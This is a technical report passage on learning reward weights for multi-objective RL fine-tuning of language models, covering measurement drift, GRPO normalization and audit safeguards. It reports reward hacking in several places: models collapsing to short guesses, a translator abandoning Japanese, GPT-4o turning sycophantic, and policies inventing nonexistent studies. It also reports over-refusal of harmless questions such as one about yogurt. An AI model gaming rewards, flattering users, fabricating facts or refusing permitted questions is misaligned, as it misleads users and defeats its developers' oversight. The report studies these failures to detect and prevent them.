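*Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* treats fine-tuning as a black box. It changes one weight slightly, fine-tunes the model again, and divides the change in the model's parameters by the change in the weight. The inner product of this ratio with the validation gradient gives the derivative for that weight. The paper used this method to weight preference data for a one-billion-parameter Llama model and reached a training loss similar to that of three methods with full access to the derivatives.

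Learning three weights would require fine-tuning four models per round. In reinforcement learning, the estimates would also be very noisy, because two runs with identical weights can end with different parameters.

### From data weights to reward weights

The two-copy method should also work for reward components, since Gaur and colleagues' version already compares two policies by their average rewards. GRPO complicates this slightly because it divides by the spread of the weighted sum, so changing the weights also changes how much each prompt counts. The advice to update the weights slowly also applies here.

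A bigger problem is that the company would first have to put its reward components on a common scale. Data sources usually share one kind of loss, so their losses are already roughly comparable.

Validation also takes more work for the coding company, which needs fresh answers at every weight update. Verma and colleagues can compute their outer loss on recorded conversations because it measures how well the model predicts the outcomes of recorded moves, though it does not directly measure how well the model's own conversations go. Data weighting is also easier to test, since researchers can mix sources in a known ratio and check whether a method recovers it.

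A simpler option would be to modify the gradient method of Lu and colleagues. The company could replace the sum of the training gradients with the policy gradient of its validation score, estimated from new answers to held-out prompts. The influence would then be a real one-step hypergradient, but it would still miss effects that appear later in training. None of the language-model papers discussed here tests this combination.

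Timings from He and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the added computation. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each extra gradient took about 55 seconds, and an ordinary training step took 69 seconds. The four gradients needed for three reward components and the validation score would therefore add about 220 seconds, plus the time to generate and score the validation answers. Updating the weights only at every tenth step would reduce the average gradient time added to 22 seconds per step, about a third of the time for an ordinary step.

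The company could compute the weight updates from gradients without clipping or the KL penalty, and still use both when it trains the policy. This would make the hypergradient slightly less accurate, but a faulty reward could not move the policy as far.

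## Why the learned balance can shift toward what is easier to measure

Measurement drift, the shift of weight toward objectives that are easier to measure, can happen even when the hypergradient is exact, if the validation score captures one objective more fully than another. For example, the coding assistant's tests catch most wrong programs, but a language model's rating of clarity is only a rough guide to whether a beginner would understand the explanation.

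### Easy to measure, easy to earn, quick to improve

An objective is easy to measure if its score closely follows what the company cares about. It is easy to earn if the policy already gets the reward often, or could get it with a simple change in behavior. It is quick to improve if extra weight produces gains within a few training steps. The coding assistant's objectives would probably compare like this:

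| Objective | Measuring it | Earning it | Improving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Easy, by running tests | Hard | Slow |
| Brevity | Easy, by counting tokens | Easy | Quick |
| Clarity | Hard | Easy if the judge rewards surface features such as headings | Quick for the surface features, slow for the rest |

Ease of measurement affects the weights through the validation score. The score rises by the full value of a real gain in correctness, but it may rise by only part of the value of a real gain in clarity. Its derivative with respect to the clarity weight is then too small. Neither a longer look-ahead nor a larger validation set with the same judge fixes this.

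How easily a reward is earned affects its weight through the training gradient. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *COPO* how GRPO loses its learning signal when the sampled answers to a prompt are all right or all wrong. If the assistant fails a problem on every attempt, correctness has no gradient on that problem and its weight has a derivative of zero, however much the company values correct programs. The failed answers still differ in length, so if brevity counts in the validation score, its weight can rise while these answers do nothing to raise the correctness weight.

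When the look-ahead is short, as in the quadratic example, quick gains from brevity can outweigh larger but slower gains from clarity, even if the company measures everything perfectly.

Strictly speaking, only faulty measurement causes measurement drift. But all three effects can produce the same weights, so a developer who sees the weight on brevity increase can't identify the cause from the weights alone.

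### A score that counts half of one objective

A small example isolates the effect of measurement. Suppose a policy has a fixed amount of effort and puts a share $x$ into one objective and $1-x$ into another. Both have diminishing returns, and the true value of the result is

$$T(x)=\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{1-x}.$$

The best policy splits its effort equally, for a true value of 1.414. Now suppose the validation score counts only half of the second objective:

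$$V(x)=\sqrt{x}+\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{1-x}.$$

This score is highest at $x=0.8$, where $\sqrt{1-x}$ is half of $\sqrt{x}$. Moving $x$ from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the validation score from 1.061 to 1.118 but lowers the true value from 1.414 to 1.342.

Suppose the training reward measures both objectives fully and gives them weights $w$ and $1-w$. With equal weights, training finds the equal split, which is the best possible policy. The derivative of the true value with respect to $w$ is zero there, so the weights should not change. But the derivative of the validation score is 0.71, so the algorithm raises $w$ until it reaches two-thirds. This makes the balance worse, even though the hypergradient is exact and the training is perfect.

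If the score multiplies the second objective by $m$, the first objective's best share of effort is $1/(1+m^2)$ and its learned weight is $1/(1+m)$.

| Multiple of the second objective counted | Effort on the first | Learned weight on the first | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.342 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.414 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 1.412 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.342 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 1.213 |
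| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |

Missing a tenth of the second objective lowers the true value by only about 0.1%, but missing half lowers it by 5%, and missing all of it lowers it by 29%. Counting the objective twice lowers the true value as much as counting half of it.

The problem doesn't always show in the weights. If the training reward uses the same faulty scorer as the validation score, it also registers only half of the second objective. The learned weights are then 0.5 and 0.5, which looks balanced, but the policy still puts 80% of its effort into the first objective. The company wouldn't notice this unless it measured the second objective in some other way.

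If the company knew that its score captured half of clarity, it could double the constant on clarity and recover the right balance, but it rarely knows the fraction. The missing half may also differ in kind from the half the score captures. For example, a judge might score headings and short sentences but not whether the explanation addresses the confusing step. A larger constant would then mostly produce more headings.

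### Random errors and systematic ones

A measure can be noisy without being biased. Suppose the judge rates clarity 0.1 too high half the time and 0.1 too low the other half, regardless of the answer. If the validation score is a fixed weighted sum, these errors cancel on average, and so do their effects on the hypergradient. The noise makes the weights vary more from update to update, but it doesn't push them toward correctness.

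The errors do create a bias if they compress the scale. A judge that avoids extreme ratings might turn a real difference of four points into a difference of two ($m=0.5$ in the table). Random mistakes in yes-or-no verdicts have the same effect. If the judge gets a quarter of its verdicts wrong, a policy whose explanations are clear 80% of the time scores 65%, and one whose explanations are clear 60% of the time scores 55%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10. The mistakes don't average to zero because they can only lower the score of a clear explanation and raise that of an unclear one.

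Missing labels can also shift the balance toward what is easier to measure. If people rate the clarity of only half the validation answers and the software records the missing ratings as zero, clarity counts half as much as it should in the validation score. Averaging over only the rated answers avoids this if those answers were chosen at random. If raters tend to skip long explanations, the average gives little information about how clear those explanations are.

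Dividing a score by its spread can also turn otherwise harmless noise into a bias. Suppose real differences in clarity have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.17. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so dividing by it leaves each real difference half as large as it would be with an exact judge. A developer who standardizes the validation components to put them on a common scale would therefore give too little weight to the noisiest ones.

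### How weighting rules treat a noisy objective

Rules that set weights from training data can raise or lower the weight of a noisy objective. Suppose correctness and clarity both average 0.6 and their true values both have a standard deviation of 0.1, but the judge's errors raise the standard deviation of the clarity scores to 0.2.

SAW, the method of He and colleagues, weights each component by its spread relative to its mean. It would give clarity two-thirds of the weight and correctness one-third, although the two differ only in how well the company measures them. With GRPO, the extra weight amplifies the judge's errors along with the real differences. With GDPO, the effect roughly cancels, because GDPO divides each component by its spread before SAW multiplies by it. He and colleagues were more concerned with noise in components where the policy already scores nearly perfectly. In their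 example of four answers, GDPO's division turned fluctuations of 0.05 in a nearly perfect score into advantages of 1.41, close to the 1.73 that it gave to a real difference on another component. SAW corrects this by giving little weight to the nearly perfect score, whose spread is small relative to its mean. But it can't distinguish variation caused by real differences between answers from variation caused by an unreliable judge.

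FedMOA, the federated method of Wang and colleagues, would move the weights the other way, because it gives more weight to components whose gradient is consistent from one step to the next. An objective that is measured with less noise therefore gains weight. Suppose the correctness gradient is always 1, and the clarity gradient has a steady part of 0.5 plus enough independent noise to bring its typical size to 1. The product of successive gradients then averages 1 for correctness and 0.25 for clarity. At the method's rate of 0.01, clarity loses about 0.004 of its weight at each update, or nearly 0.2 after 50 updates.

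Computing the hypergradient on separate validation data is safer, but only if the scoring errors in the training and validation sets are unrelated. When one judge scores the training answers and different people score the validation answers, the judge's random errors have no consistent relation to the validation gradient and cancel on average. If the same judge scores both, any systematic preference affects both sets of scores. Suppose the judge gives higher clarity scores to answers with bullet points. Training for clarity then produces more bullet points, which raises the validation score and, with it, the clarity weight. A badly measured objective tends to lose weight when its score fails to reflect real improvement, and to gain weight when its score rises without real improvement.

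### Paying someone for several tasks

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how to pay a worker who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

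In the model, a teacher puts effort $t_1$ into basic skills and $t_2$ into higher-order thinking. The employer sees only a noisy measure of $t_1$ and pays a fixed wage plus a rate $\alpha$ for each unit of measured performance. The teacher's effort has a personal cost $C$ and brings the employer a benefit $B$. If the teacher puts some effort into both tasks, the best rate is

$$\alpha=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma^2\,(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22})}.$$

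The subscripts denote derivatives, so $B_1$ is the marginal benefit of effort on basic skills and $C_{12}$ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. The teacher's dislike of risk is $r$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the test.

The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the amount of effort the teacher takes away from thinking skills for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. The numerator is the benefit of more basic skills minus the benefit lost from teaching fewer thinking skills. The denominator lowers the rate further when the test is noisy, because uncertain pay makes the teacher worse off. Suppose both kinds of teaching are worth 1 per unit, $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are 2, and $C_{12}$ is 1. With a perfect test, the best rate is 0.5, half of what a unit of basic skills is worth. If $r\sigma^2$ is 1, the rate falls to 0.2. If thinking skills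 are instead worth 3 per unit, the formula gives a negative rate.

So when an important task is hard to measure, Holmstrom and Milgrom advise weakening the incentive on the measured task too, even if its measure is excellent. In an extreme case, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not how carefully the contractor works, and careless work is worthless. Any bonus for speed then draws all the effort away from care, so the best contract pays a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. The coding company might, for example, have one model write the program and another explain it.

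Updating the weights with a hypergradient does not follow this advice, because it improves only what the validation score contains. In the numerical example with a perfect test, an employer who ignored thinking skills would set $B_2$ to zero and pay a rate of 1 instead of 0.5. Learning weights from a score that omits clarity is the same mistake.

The analogy fails when incentives are weak. The contractor in the model enjoys working up to a point and will do a reasonable job for a fixed wage, but a language model with no reward stops changing, so any clarity it has comes from earlier training. The closest equivalent of a fixed wage is probably to keep the policy near its starting point, with a strong KL penalty or fewer training steps. Lowering all the weights is impossible if they must add up to 1, and even without that constraint, GRPO's normalization would cancel the reduction.

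Effort and risk also mean different things for a language model than for a worker. A policy that maximizes its average reward is indifferent to risk, so the formula's denominator has no direct counterpart. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a worker's ability to manipulate the measure can play the same role as risk, and that interpretation fits a language model better. A model also has no fixed stock of effort to divide. Training on one objective can improve another, as seemed to happen with accuracy and clarity in the experiments of Lu and colleagues. The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ would then be negative, and the formula would favor a stronger incentive on the measured objective.

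### Rewards with more spread

The evidence from language models is indirect because neither the experiments nor the product failure described below involved weights learned from a validation set. People set the weights, or a rule computed them from training rewards. These cases show how optimizing a combined reward can improve one objective while worsening another, which is one necessary part of the risk.

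*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for large groups and uncorrelated rewards, each reward's correlation with GRPO's advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's standard deviation is about 5.1 and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The policy therefore learns almost entirely from the more variable reward.

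One experiment used GRPO to train a three-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more. Training raised the model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model became more readable by this measure by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually by not writing Japanese at all. One answer in plain English scored 0.99 for readability. A separate language model preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

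MO-GRPO, the proposed remedy, divides each reward by its own spread before adding them together, much as GDPO does. Trained with MO-GRPO, the Llama model scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy, and its translations won 68.8% of the comparisons. The damage from plain GRPO varied between models. Sarashina, a Japanese model, also lost accuracy under GRPO, but the judge still preferred its translations to the original model's 66% of the time.

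Noise alone can let one reward dominate the others. In a simpler experiment, Ichihara and colleagues gave a policy 50 actions and three rewards that favored the same actions, but with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. The noisiest reward dominated the total, so GRPO improved slowly or not at all on the other two. This is the reverse of measurement drift, because the worst-measured reward had the most influence.

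### Rewards that are easier to earn

Equalizing the spread of the rewards does not solve the problem of one being much easier to earn than another. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studies a primary reward, such as correctness, combined with an auxiliary reward, such as brevity. In its model, the policy can aim for either reward or for neither. Suppose a short guess always earns the brevity reward and is correct 10% of the time, while a careful solution is correct 91% of the time and short 10% of the time. If each reward counts for 1, the guess averages 1.10 and the careful solution 1.01, because the policy can earn the brevity reward more reliably than the correctness reward.

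Li and colleagues proved that GRPO's average update then leads the policy to guess, whatever its starting probabilities. In one case they traced, the policy began with a 45% chance of a careful solution and a 5% chance of a guess. The careful solution became more likely at first, but the policy later shifted to guessing. If correctness is really worth 0.9 and brevity 0.1, the policy ends with an average value of 0.19, compared with 0.83 for careful solutions.

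Both rewards in this theorem are accurate, so it is about which reward is easier to earn, not which is easier to measure. The guess has the higher total when the two rewards count equally, so the result is an error only if the developer doesn't value them equally.

The experiments trained Qwen models on mathematics with a reward for answers under 200 tokens. The table shows the percentage of problems that a model solved at least once in four attempts, followed by its average answer length in tokens.

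| Training reward | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 14.0% / 479 | 7.6% / 497 |
| Correctness only | 48.1% / 328 | 63.4% / 310 |
| Equal weights | 13.8% / 9 | 22.0% / 9 |
| 0.9 on correctness, 0.1 on brevity | 20.2% / 40 | 21.3% / 9 |
| MO-GRPO | 15.1% / 9 | 21.7% / 9 |
| Brevity credited only if correct | 45.3% / 220 | 58.1% / 175 |

With equal weights, both models learned to write a nine-token guess with no reasoning. Even a weight of 0.1 on brevity caused this in the larger model. MO-GRPO failed too, although the theorem does not cover it. A mild KL penalty did not prevent the collapse, and a strong one stopped the models from learning.

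Another test imitated a flawed grader by giving the auxiliary reward to any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the right answers were negative. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the smaller model gave negative answers almost every time and solved 4.0% of the problems, while the larger one did not and solved 61.6%. Weights that are safe for one model may therefore fail for another. Results were similar when the task was writing programs. With equal weights on passing the tests and exiting within three milliseconds, 98% of the smaller model's programs exited immediately, and it solved none of the problems.

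#### Why a smaller weight may not help

GRPO's normalization explains much of this shift. Suppose the model gives eight wrong answers to a hard problem, four short and four long. With a brevity weight of 0.1, the short answers earn 0.1 and the long ones 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A brevity weight of 0.5 or 0.001 gives the same advantages. Li and colleagues calculated that when no answer can earn both the primary and auxiliary rewards, an auxiliary reward with a thousandth of the primary one's weight still prevailed if attempts at the primary reward succeeded only 20% of the time.

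On such a prompt, the training step doesn't change when the brevity weight changes slightly, so the prompt contributes nothing to the hypergradient. Only a weight of exactly zero would remove the incentive for brevity, and a softmax never gives one. A developer could avoid this by normalizing with a fixed constant instead of the group's spread, but the easier reward can still outweigh the others if its weight is too large.

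Li and colleagues also tried adjusting the weight on the auxiliary reward during training, raising it if fewer than half of the answers earned that reward and lowering it otherwise. Once the model began giving short answers, the weight fell to zero within about 20 steps, and the model trained on correctness alone for the rest of the run. The smaller model still solved only 14.0% of the problems at the end, probably because it had already stopped producing the longer solutions that correctness could have rewarded by the time the weight reached zero.

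#### Crediting the auxiliary reward only after success

The last row of the table uses Li and colleagues' remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating. For one primary reward $R_P$ and one auxiliary reward $R_A$, each either 0 or 1, the training reward is

$$R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda$ at 1, as in the experiments, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct short answer 1. Li and colleagues proved that, in their model, GRPO then settles on the behavior that aims for the primary reward, as long as that behavior sometimes succeeds. Compared with training on correctness alone, the remedy, which resembles the conditional length reward in the GDPO experiments, shortened answers by 33% to 44% and reduced the share of problems solved by three to five percentage points.

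To choose the primary reward, Li and colleagues briefly train a separate copy of the model on each reward and pick the reward that changes the model's outputs least. They reason that a reward with an easy exploit will push the model toward strange behavior. This method picked correctness in every test, and the auxiliary rewards changed the outputs roughly 3 to 23 times as much. They acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee a good reward. A useless reward that the model could hardly affect would also change the outputs very little.

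Gating protects only the primary objective. In these experiments, that was correctness, which the researchers could check against a known answer or with tests. For the coding company, gating would stop brevity from replacing correctness, but it wouldn't make the clarity score more accurate. If tests are both the primary reward and the best measurement, gating further protects an objective that measurement drift would already favor.

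### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

A case closer to measurement drift occurred in ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a GPT‑4o update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favor agreeable answers, so the new reward probably added to the shift. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

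None of the tests before release specifically measured sycophancy either. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the model because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

If OpenAI had learned its reward weights from a validation score based on those evaluations and user ratings, the score would probably have favored the same change, because it would have included users' approval but no measure of sycophancy. This is an inference, since OpenAI did not say it learned its weights this way. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI published neither the weights nor separate tests of each change, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from the new reward.

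### Weights that move away from easy objectives

Adaptive weights often do the opposite of what these failures would suggest, because several rules reduce a component's weight as it saturates and its gradient shrinks and its scores stop varying. In FedMOA's runs, accuracy gained weight as the easier format rewards leveled off. In He and colleagues' tool-calling run, SAW moved weight from correctness to format, and format then plateaued sooner than with fixed weights. In both cases, weight moved away from what the model had learned first.

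Wang and colleagues also report that answers did not get longer during training, and take this as a sign that the model was not exploiting its rewards. That rules out padding, but not the kind of collapse into shorter answers that Li and colleagues found. The robot experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues are stronger counter-evidence. They showed that learned weights can suppress a misleading reward when the outer score is trustworthy.

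However, these results provide little evidence about what happens when the outer score is incomplete. Simple rules could check accuracy and format exactly in FedMOA's runs, and simulators could check success exactly in the robot tasks. The run by Lu and colleagues comes closer to testing an incomplete score, because its clarity reward relied on marker words. Weight later shifted from clarity to accuracy in that run, which is consistent with a drift toward what is easier to measure, but it could also have shifted because accuracy was slower to learn.

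Drift from faulty measurement is likely to last longer than drift from quick improvement. An objective that improves quickly soon has little room left to improve, so it loses its advantage. But a score that counts only half of clarity still counts only half of it at the end of training, so nothing in the validation data corrects the weight. In the square-root example, the weights settle at two-thirds and one-third and stay there.

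Researchers could test for this shift directly by taking two objectives they can measure exactly, leaving half of one out of the validation score, and checking whether the learned weights move toward the other. Repeating the experiment with the complete score would separate the effect of incomplete measurement from the effect of one objective being faster or easier to earn. None of the studies discussed here ran this test.

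## Checking the learned weights and limiting the damage

A high validation score is weak evidence that an assistant trained with learned weights is ready for release, because the algorithm chose the weights to raise that score. To decide whether to release the assistant, the coding company needs measurements that weren't used in training, and it should choose them before the run starts.

### Before the run

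The approver should start by listing what the validation score leaves out. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) gives an example of a harmful omission. Sahoo and Shenk used GRPO to train an eight-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, with rewards for citing cases, using legal terms and writing at length. The reward did not require an answer. It rose during training while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7.2%, because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. The 256-token limit may explain part or all of this, since it cut off long responses before the final line. This was a single run, but an approver who had listed "gives an answer" as an omission would have known to check for it.

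For the coding assistant, the list might look like this:

| Objective | What the score counts | What it leaves out | Possible audit measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Tests passed | Security flaws and untested inputs | New tests from another team |
| Brevity | Tokens | Whether the missing text was needed | Share of users who have to ask again |
| Clarity | A language model's rating | Whether a beginner understands | Whether a beginner can modify the program after reading the explanation |

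An audit measure is one the company doesn't use to train the policy or adjust the weights. It should also work differently from the reward. Sahoo and Shenk built a warning score from the same three features they rewarded, and it mostly tracked length. It averaged 0.84 out of 1 before training and 0.98 afterward, when nearly every response was both near the ceiling and wrong.

If the audit measure is a language model, it should come from a different model family than the policy. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found that reward models favored responses from their own family by about 0.1 standard deviations. The bias did not grow during training, so it matters most when the company compares models from different families.

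An audit measure becomes less independent with repeated use. If the company retrains until the audit result looks good, it is selecting on that result, much as it would on a validation score. So it should use some prompts and raters only for the final decision.

The company should also set a floor and a ceiling for each weight. From starting weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, it might allow 0.40 to 0.65 for correctness, 0.10 to 0.30 for brevity and 0.15 to 0.40 for clarity. These limits are of little use unless the reward components share a common scale. Short training runs with weights at the ends of each range can show whether the resulting policies are acceptable. If a weight reaches a limit during training and stays there, the hypergradient is still pushing it past the limit, and the company should find out why before widening the range.

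The last step before training is to write down which audit results would stop the run. OpenAI overruled its expert testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update, and a threshold set in advance is harder to overrule than doubts like these.

### During the run

At each weight update, the company should log the weights, each component's average and spread on the validation prompts, and each component's derivative with its standard error. If a weight keeps moving while the differences between derivatives are within their sampling error, the movement is probably due to chance. The weighted training reward is a poor measure of progress because it can rise when only the weights have changed.

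The audit measures belong in the same log. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to satisfy lists of criteria for medical answers. Every 20 steps, they graded its answers to a separate set of medical questions with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much per token, so they did not train with it. The model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%.

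Yang and colleagues treat it as the warning sign when one judge's curve falls while the other's rises, because a fixed difference in strictness cannot cause this. The size of the gap between the judges proves little, since one may simply be stricter. The researchers acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might change as the policy changes, so they also looked at which criteria the training judge accepted and the stronger one rejected. The coding company should also read a sample of the answers on which the judges disagreed in this way.

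An audit measure doesn't have to fall for something to be wrong. Wang and colleagues trained small language models against reward models and checked them with two stronger reward models. The stronger models' score mostly leveled off instead of falling. To measure how much of the improvement was real, they defined a capture index,

$$1-\frac{\text{gain on the audit measure}}{\text{gain in the training reward}},$$

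with both gains in standard deviations of the scores before training. If the clarity judge's score rises by 0.5 standard deviations and the audit score by 0.2, the index is 0.6, so the audit measure doesn't support 60% of the apparent gain. In one run the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. The final averages for the four combinations of policy and reward model ranged from 0.41 to 0.66. The ratio is unstable when the training reward has barely moved, so they computed it only for gains of at least 0.25.

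An average can also hide what the policy has learned. Neither of the training reward models in this experiment checked facts. Policies trained on one invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in at least 97% of tests. Policies trained on the other declined to answer ordinary factual questions in 67% or 98% of cases, depending on the kind of policy. The company would need different fixes for these two problems, and it could tell them apart only by reading the answers.

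Audits should begin early. In the legal experiment, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run.

### How to read the weights

A weight of 0.6 on correctness does not mean that correctness accounts for 60% of what matters, as an experiment in *Select-then-differentiate* (Masiha, Shen and colleagues, May 2026) shows. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, on Chinese and English instructions. The validation and test data were 60% Chinese, so the researchers could compare the learned weights with a known ratio.

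| Method | Weight on Chinese | Validation loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.500 | 2.430 | 2.407 |
| ScaleBiO | 0.623 | 2.339 | 2.371 |
| Ordinary hypergradient | 0.540 | 2.327 | 2.307 |
| HG-MS | 0.514 | 2.323 | 2.298 |

ScaleBiO is an earlier method for weighting data sources. HG-MS, the new method, trains several candidate copies of the model and computes the hypergradient from the one with the lowest validation loss. Among the three methods that learned weights, the lower the validation loss, the farther the weights were from 60%. In another test, with clean and deliberately corrupted data, ScaleBiO had the lowest validation loss but gave the clean data a weight of 0.922, while HG-MS gave it 0.962.

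Masiha and colleagues explain that the methods minimize the loss on held-out data and do not try to recover the ratio. The best training mixture may also differ from the validation mixture, for example if the model learns one language faster than the other.

HG-MS ended with almost the same weights as the equal-weights run, but its validation loss was 0.107 lower. A weight difference of 0.014 can hardly explain that gap. The gain probably came from the choice among candidate copies or from weights used earlier in training. The company should therefore look at the whole history of the weights and not assume that retraining with the final ones would produce the same assistant.

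### Comparing with fixed weights at equal compute

Next, the company should check whether learning the weights was worthwhile by comparing the result with fixed weights given the same total computing time. That total should include any failed runs and any used to choose a learning rate for the weights. At the speeds Lu and colleagues reported for their two methods, three runs with the gradient method would take about as much computing time as five simpler runs.

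The company can use the validation score to choose the best fixed weights, then compare the two assistants on the audit measures. Comparing them on the validation score would favor whichever method had fitted that score more closely. Each result should come from more than one run, since even equivalent runs can differ noticeably.

One of the fixed settings should be the average of the learned weights, held constant from the start, as Gama and Grassi did with image models. If this does equally well, the company can use these fixed weights, which are easier to inspect and reproduce.

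### Tests for measurement drift

**Rescoring with unseen reward models.** Without any new training, the company can take answers it has already collected and score them with reward models that no one used in training. Lee, Cho and Park did this in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (October 2026) for several methods that trade helpfulness against harmlessness. One of them, Rewards-in-Context, puts target reward values in the prompt and fine-tunes the model on answers that earned those values. It had trained well according to the original reward models, but its results collapsed under the new ones and fell well behind the reinforcement learning methods. Lee and colleagues' own method, MAESTRO, stayed ahead.

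The test also exposed a flaw in one of the original reward models. When harmlessness had most of the weight, the policies refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original model rewarded these refusals, and the new one penalized them. The new model was clearly right here, but often it won't be obvious which model is right. Two reward models trained on similar data may also share a flaw, so agreement between them is only modest evidence that the answers are good.

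**Adding noise to one objective.** Nobody knows exactly how much of clarity the judge misses, but the company can add a known amount of error to a good measure and observe the effect. From a saved copy of the policy, it can continue the weight updates twice with the same random seeds, once normally and once with a random quarter of the correctness verdicts reversed in the validation score. The reversals halve the measured differences in correctness between policies.

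In the earlier square-root example, the learned weights of two-thirds and one-third would return to one-half each if the score also counted only half of the well-measured objective. A shift of that size in the real run would suggest that the weights depend heavily on how well the company measures each objective. The company should repeat the normal continuation with different seeds to see how much the weights vary by chance.

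It can also add errors that average to zero. If these shift the weights, the calculation probably divides by the spread of the scores at some step. Neither version of the test can reveal an aspect of clarity that no score measures.

Human raters can judge the objective that is measured worst, which for the coding assistant is clarity. They can compare the clarity of answers to the same prompts from the learned-weight assistant and the best fixed-weight one, without knowing which is which. With 300 comparisons, the standard error is about 2.9 percentage points, so a 56% preference for one assistant would be about two standard errors from a tie. At five minutes each, the comparisons would take 25 hours.

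The raters should be the people who need the explanations. Experts may prefer a short explanation that a beginner can't follow. But beginners can think they understand when they don't, so asking them to modify the program is a better test than asking which explanation they like.

### Safeguards and what they miss

The company can also limit how much a faulty score changes the weights. Each of these safeguards has a drawback, and none prevents every failure.

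| Safeguard | Main cost | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Floor and ceiling for each weight | Short runs to choose the ranges | A policy that exploits a faulty score while the weights stay in range |
| Penalty for leaving the initial weights | Slows useful changes too | Poor initial weights |
| Hard constraints with Lagrange multipliers | Someone has to choose achievable targets | A score that meets its target without real improvement |
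| Weights fitted to withstand judge noise | Needs past answers with trusted outcomes | Judge errors that all point the same way |
| One model for many preferences | Users have to choose a balance | Faulty reward models |

#### Staying near the initial weights

*MATO* (2026) adjusts the balance between objectives while a model is writing an answer, and anchors it to weights that the user chose. A setting $\tau$ determines how strongly the anchor holds. The same idea can work during training. If $w_k^0$ is the initial weight on component $k$, $d_k$ is its derivative and the penalty is $\tau$ times the relative entropy between the new and initial weights, the best new weights are

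$$w_k=\frac{w_k^0\,e^{d_k/\tau}}{\sum_j w_j^0\,e^{d_j/\tau}}.$$

With the earlier derivatives of 0.2 for correctness and 0.02 for brevity, equal initial weights and $\tau=0.2$, the weights become 0.71 for correctness and 0.29 for brevity, and stay there as long as the derivatives don't change. Without the anchor, five updates took the correctness weight to 0.99. Lu and colleagues' penalty on distance from the previous weights limits each step, but many small steps can still add up to a large change.

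#### Hard constraints

A Lagrange multiplier is a weight that rises while a requirement is unmet. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a version for GRPO with one primary objective and a target $c_k$ for each of the others. The multipliers start at zero. After each batch, with average reward $\bar r_k$, the update is

$$\lambda_k\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta_\lambda(c_k-\bar r_k)\big).$$

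The algorithm computes a separate advantage for each objective, multiplies it by $\lambda_k$ and adds it to the primary advantage. If the clarity target is 0.70, average clarity is 0.60 and the rate $\eta_\lambda$ is 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.01 per step. It stops rising when clarity reaches 0.70 and falls if clarity goes higher.

This protects clarity even if training for it doesn't improve the validation score. But if clarity can't reach 0.70, the multiplier keeps growing. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) prevents unlimited growth by making the multipliers and the main reward's weight add up to 1, though an unreachable target could still take most of the weight from the main reward. Constraints are also least useful for clarity, where the company most needs them, because the policy may meet the target by adding headings that the judge likes.

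#### Fitting weights under artificial noise

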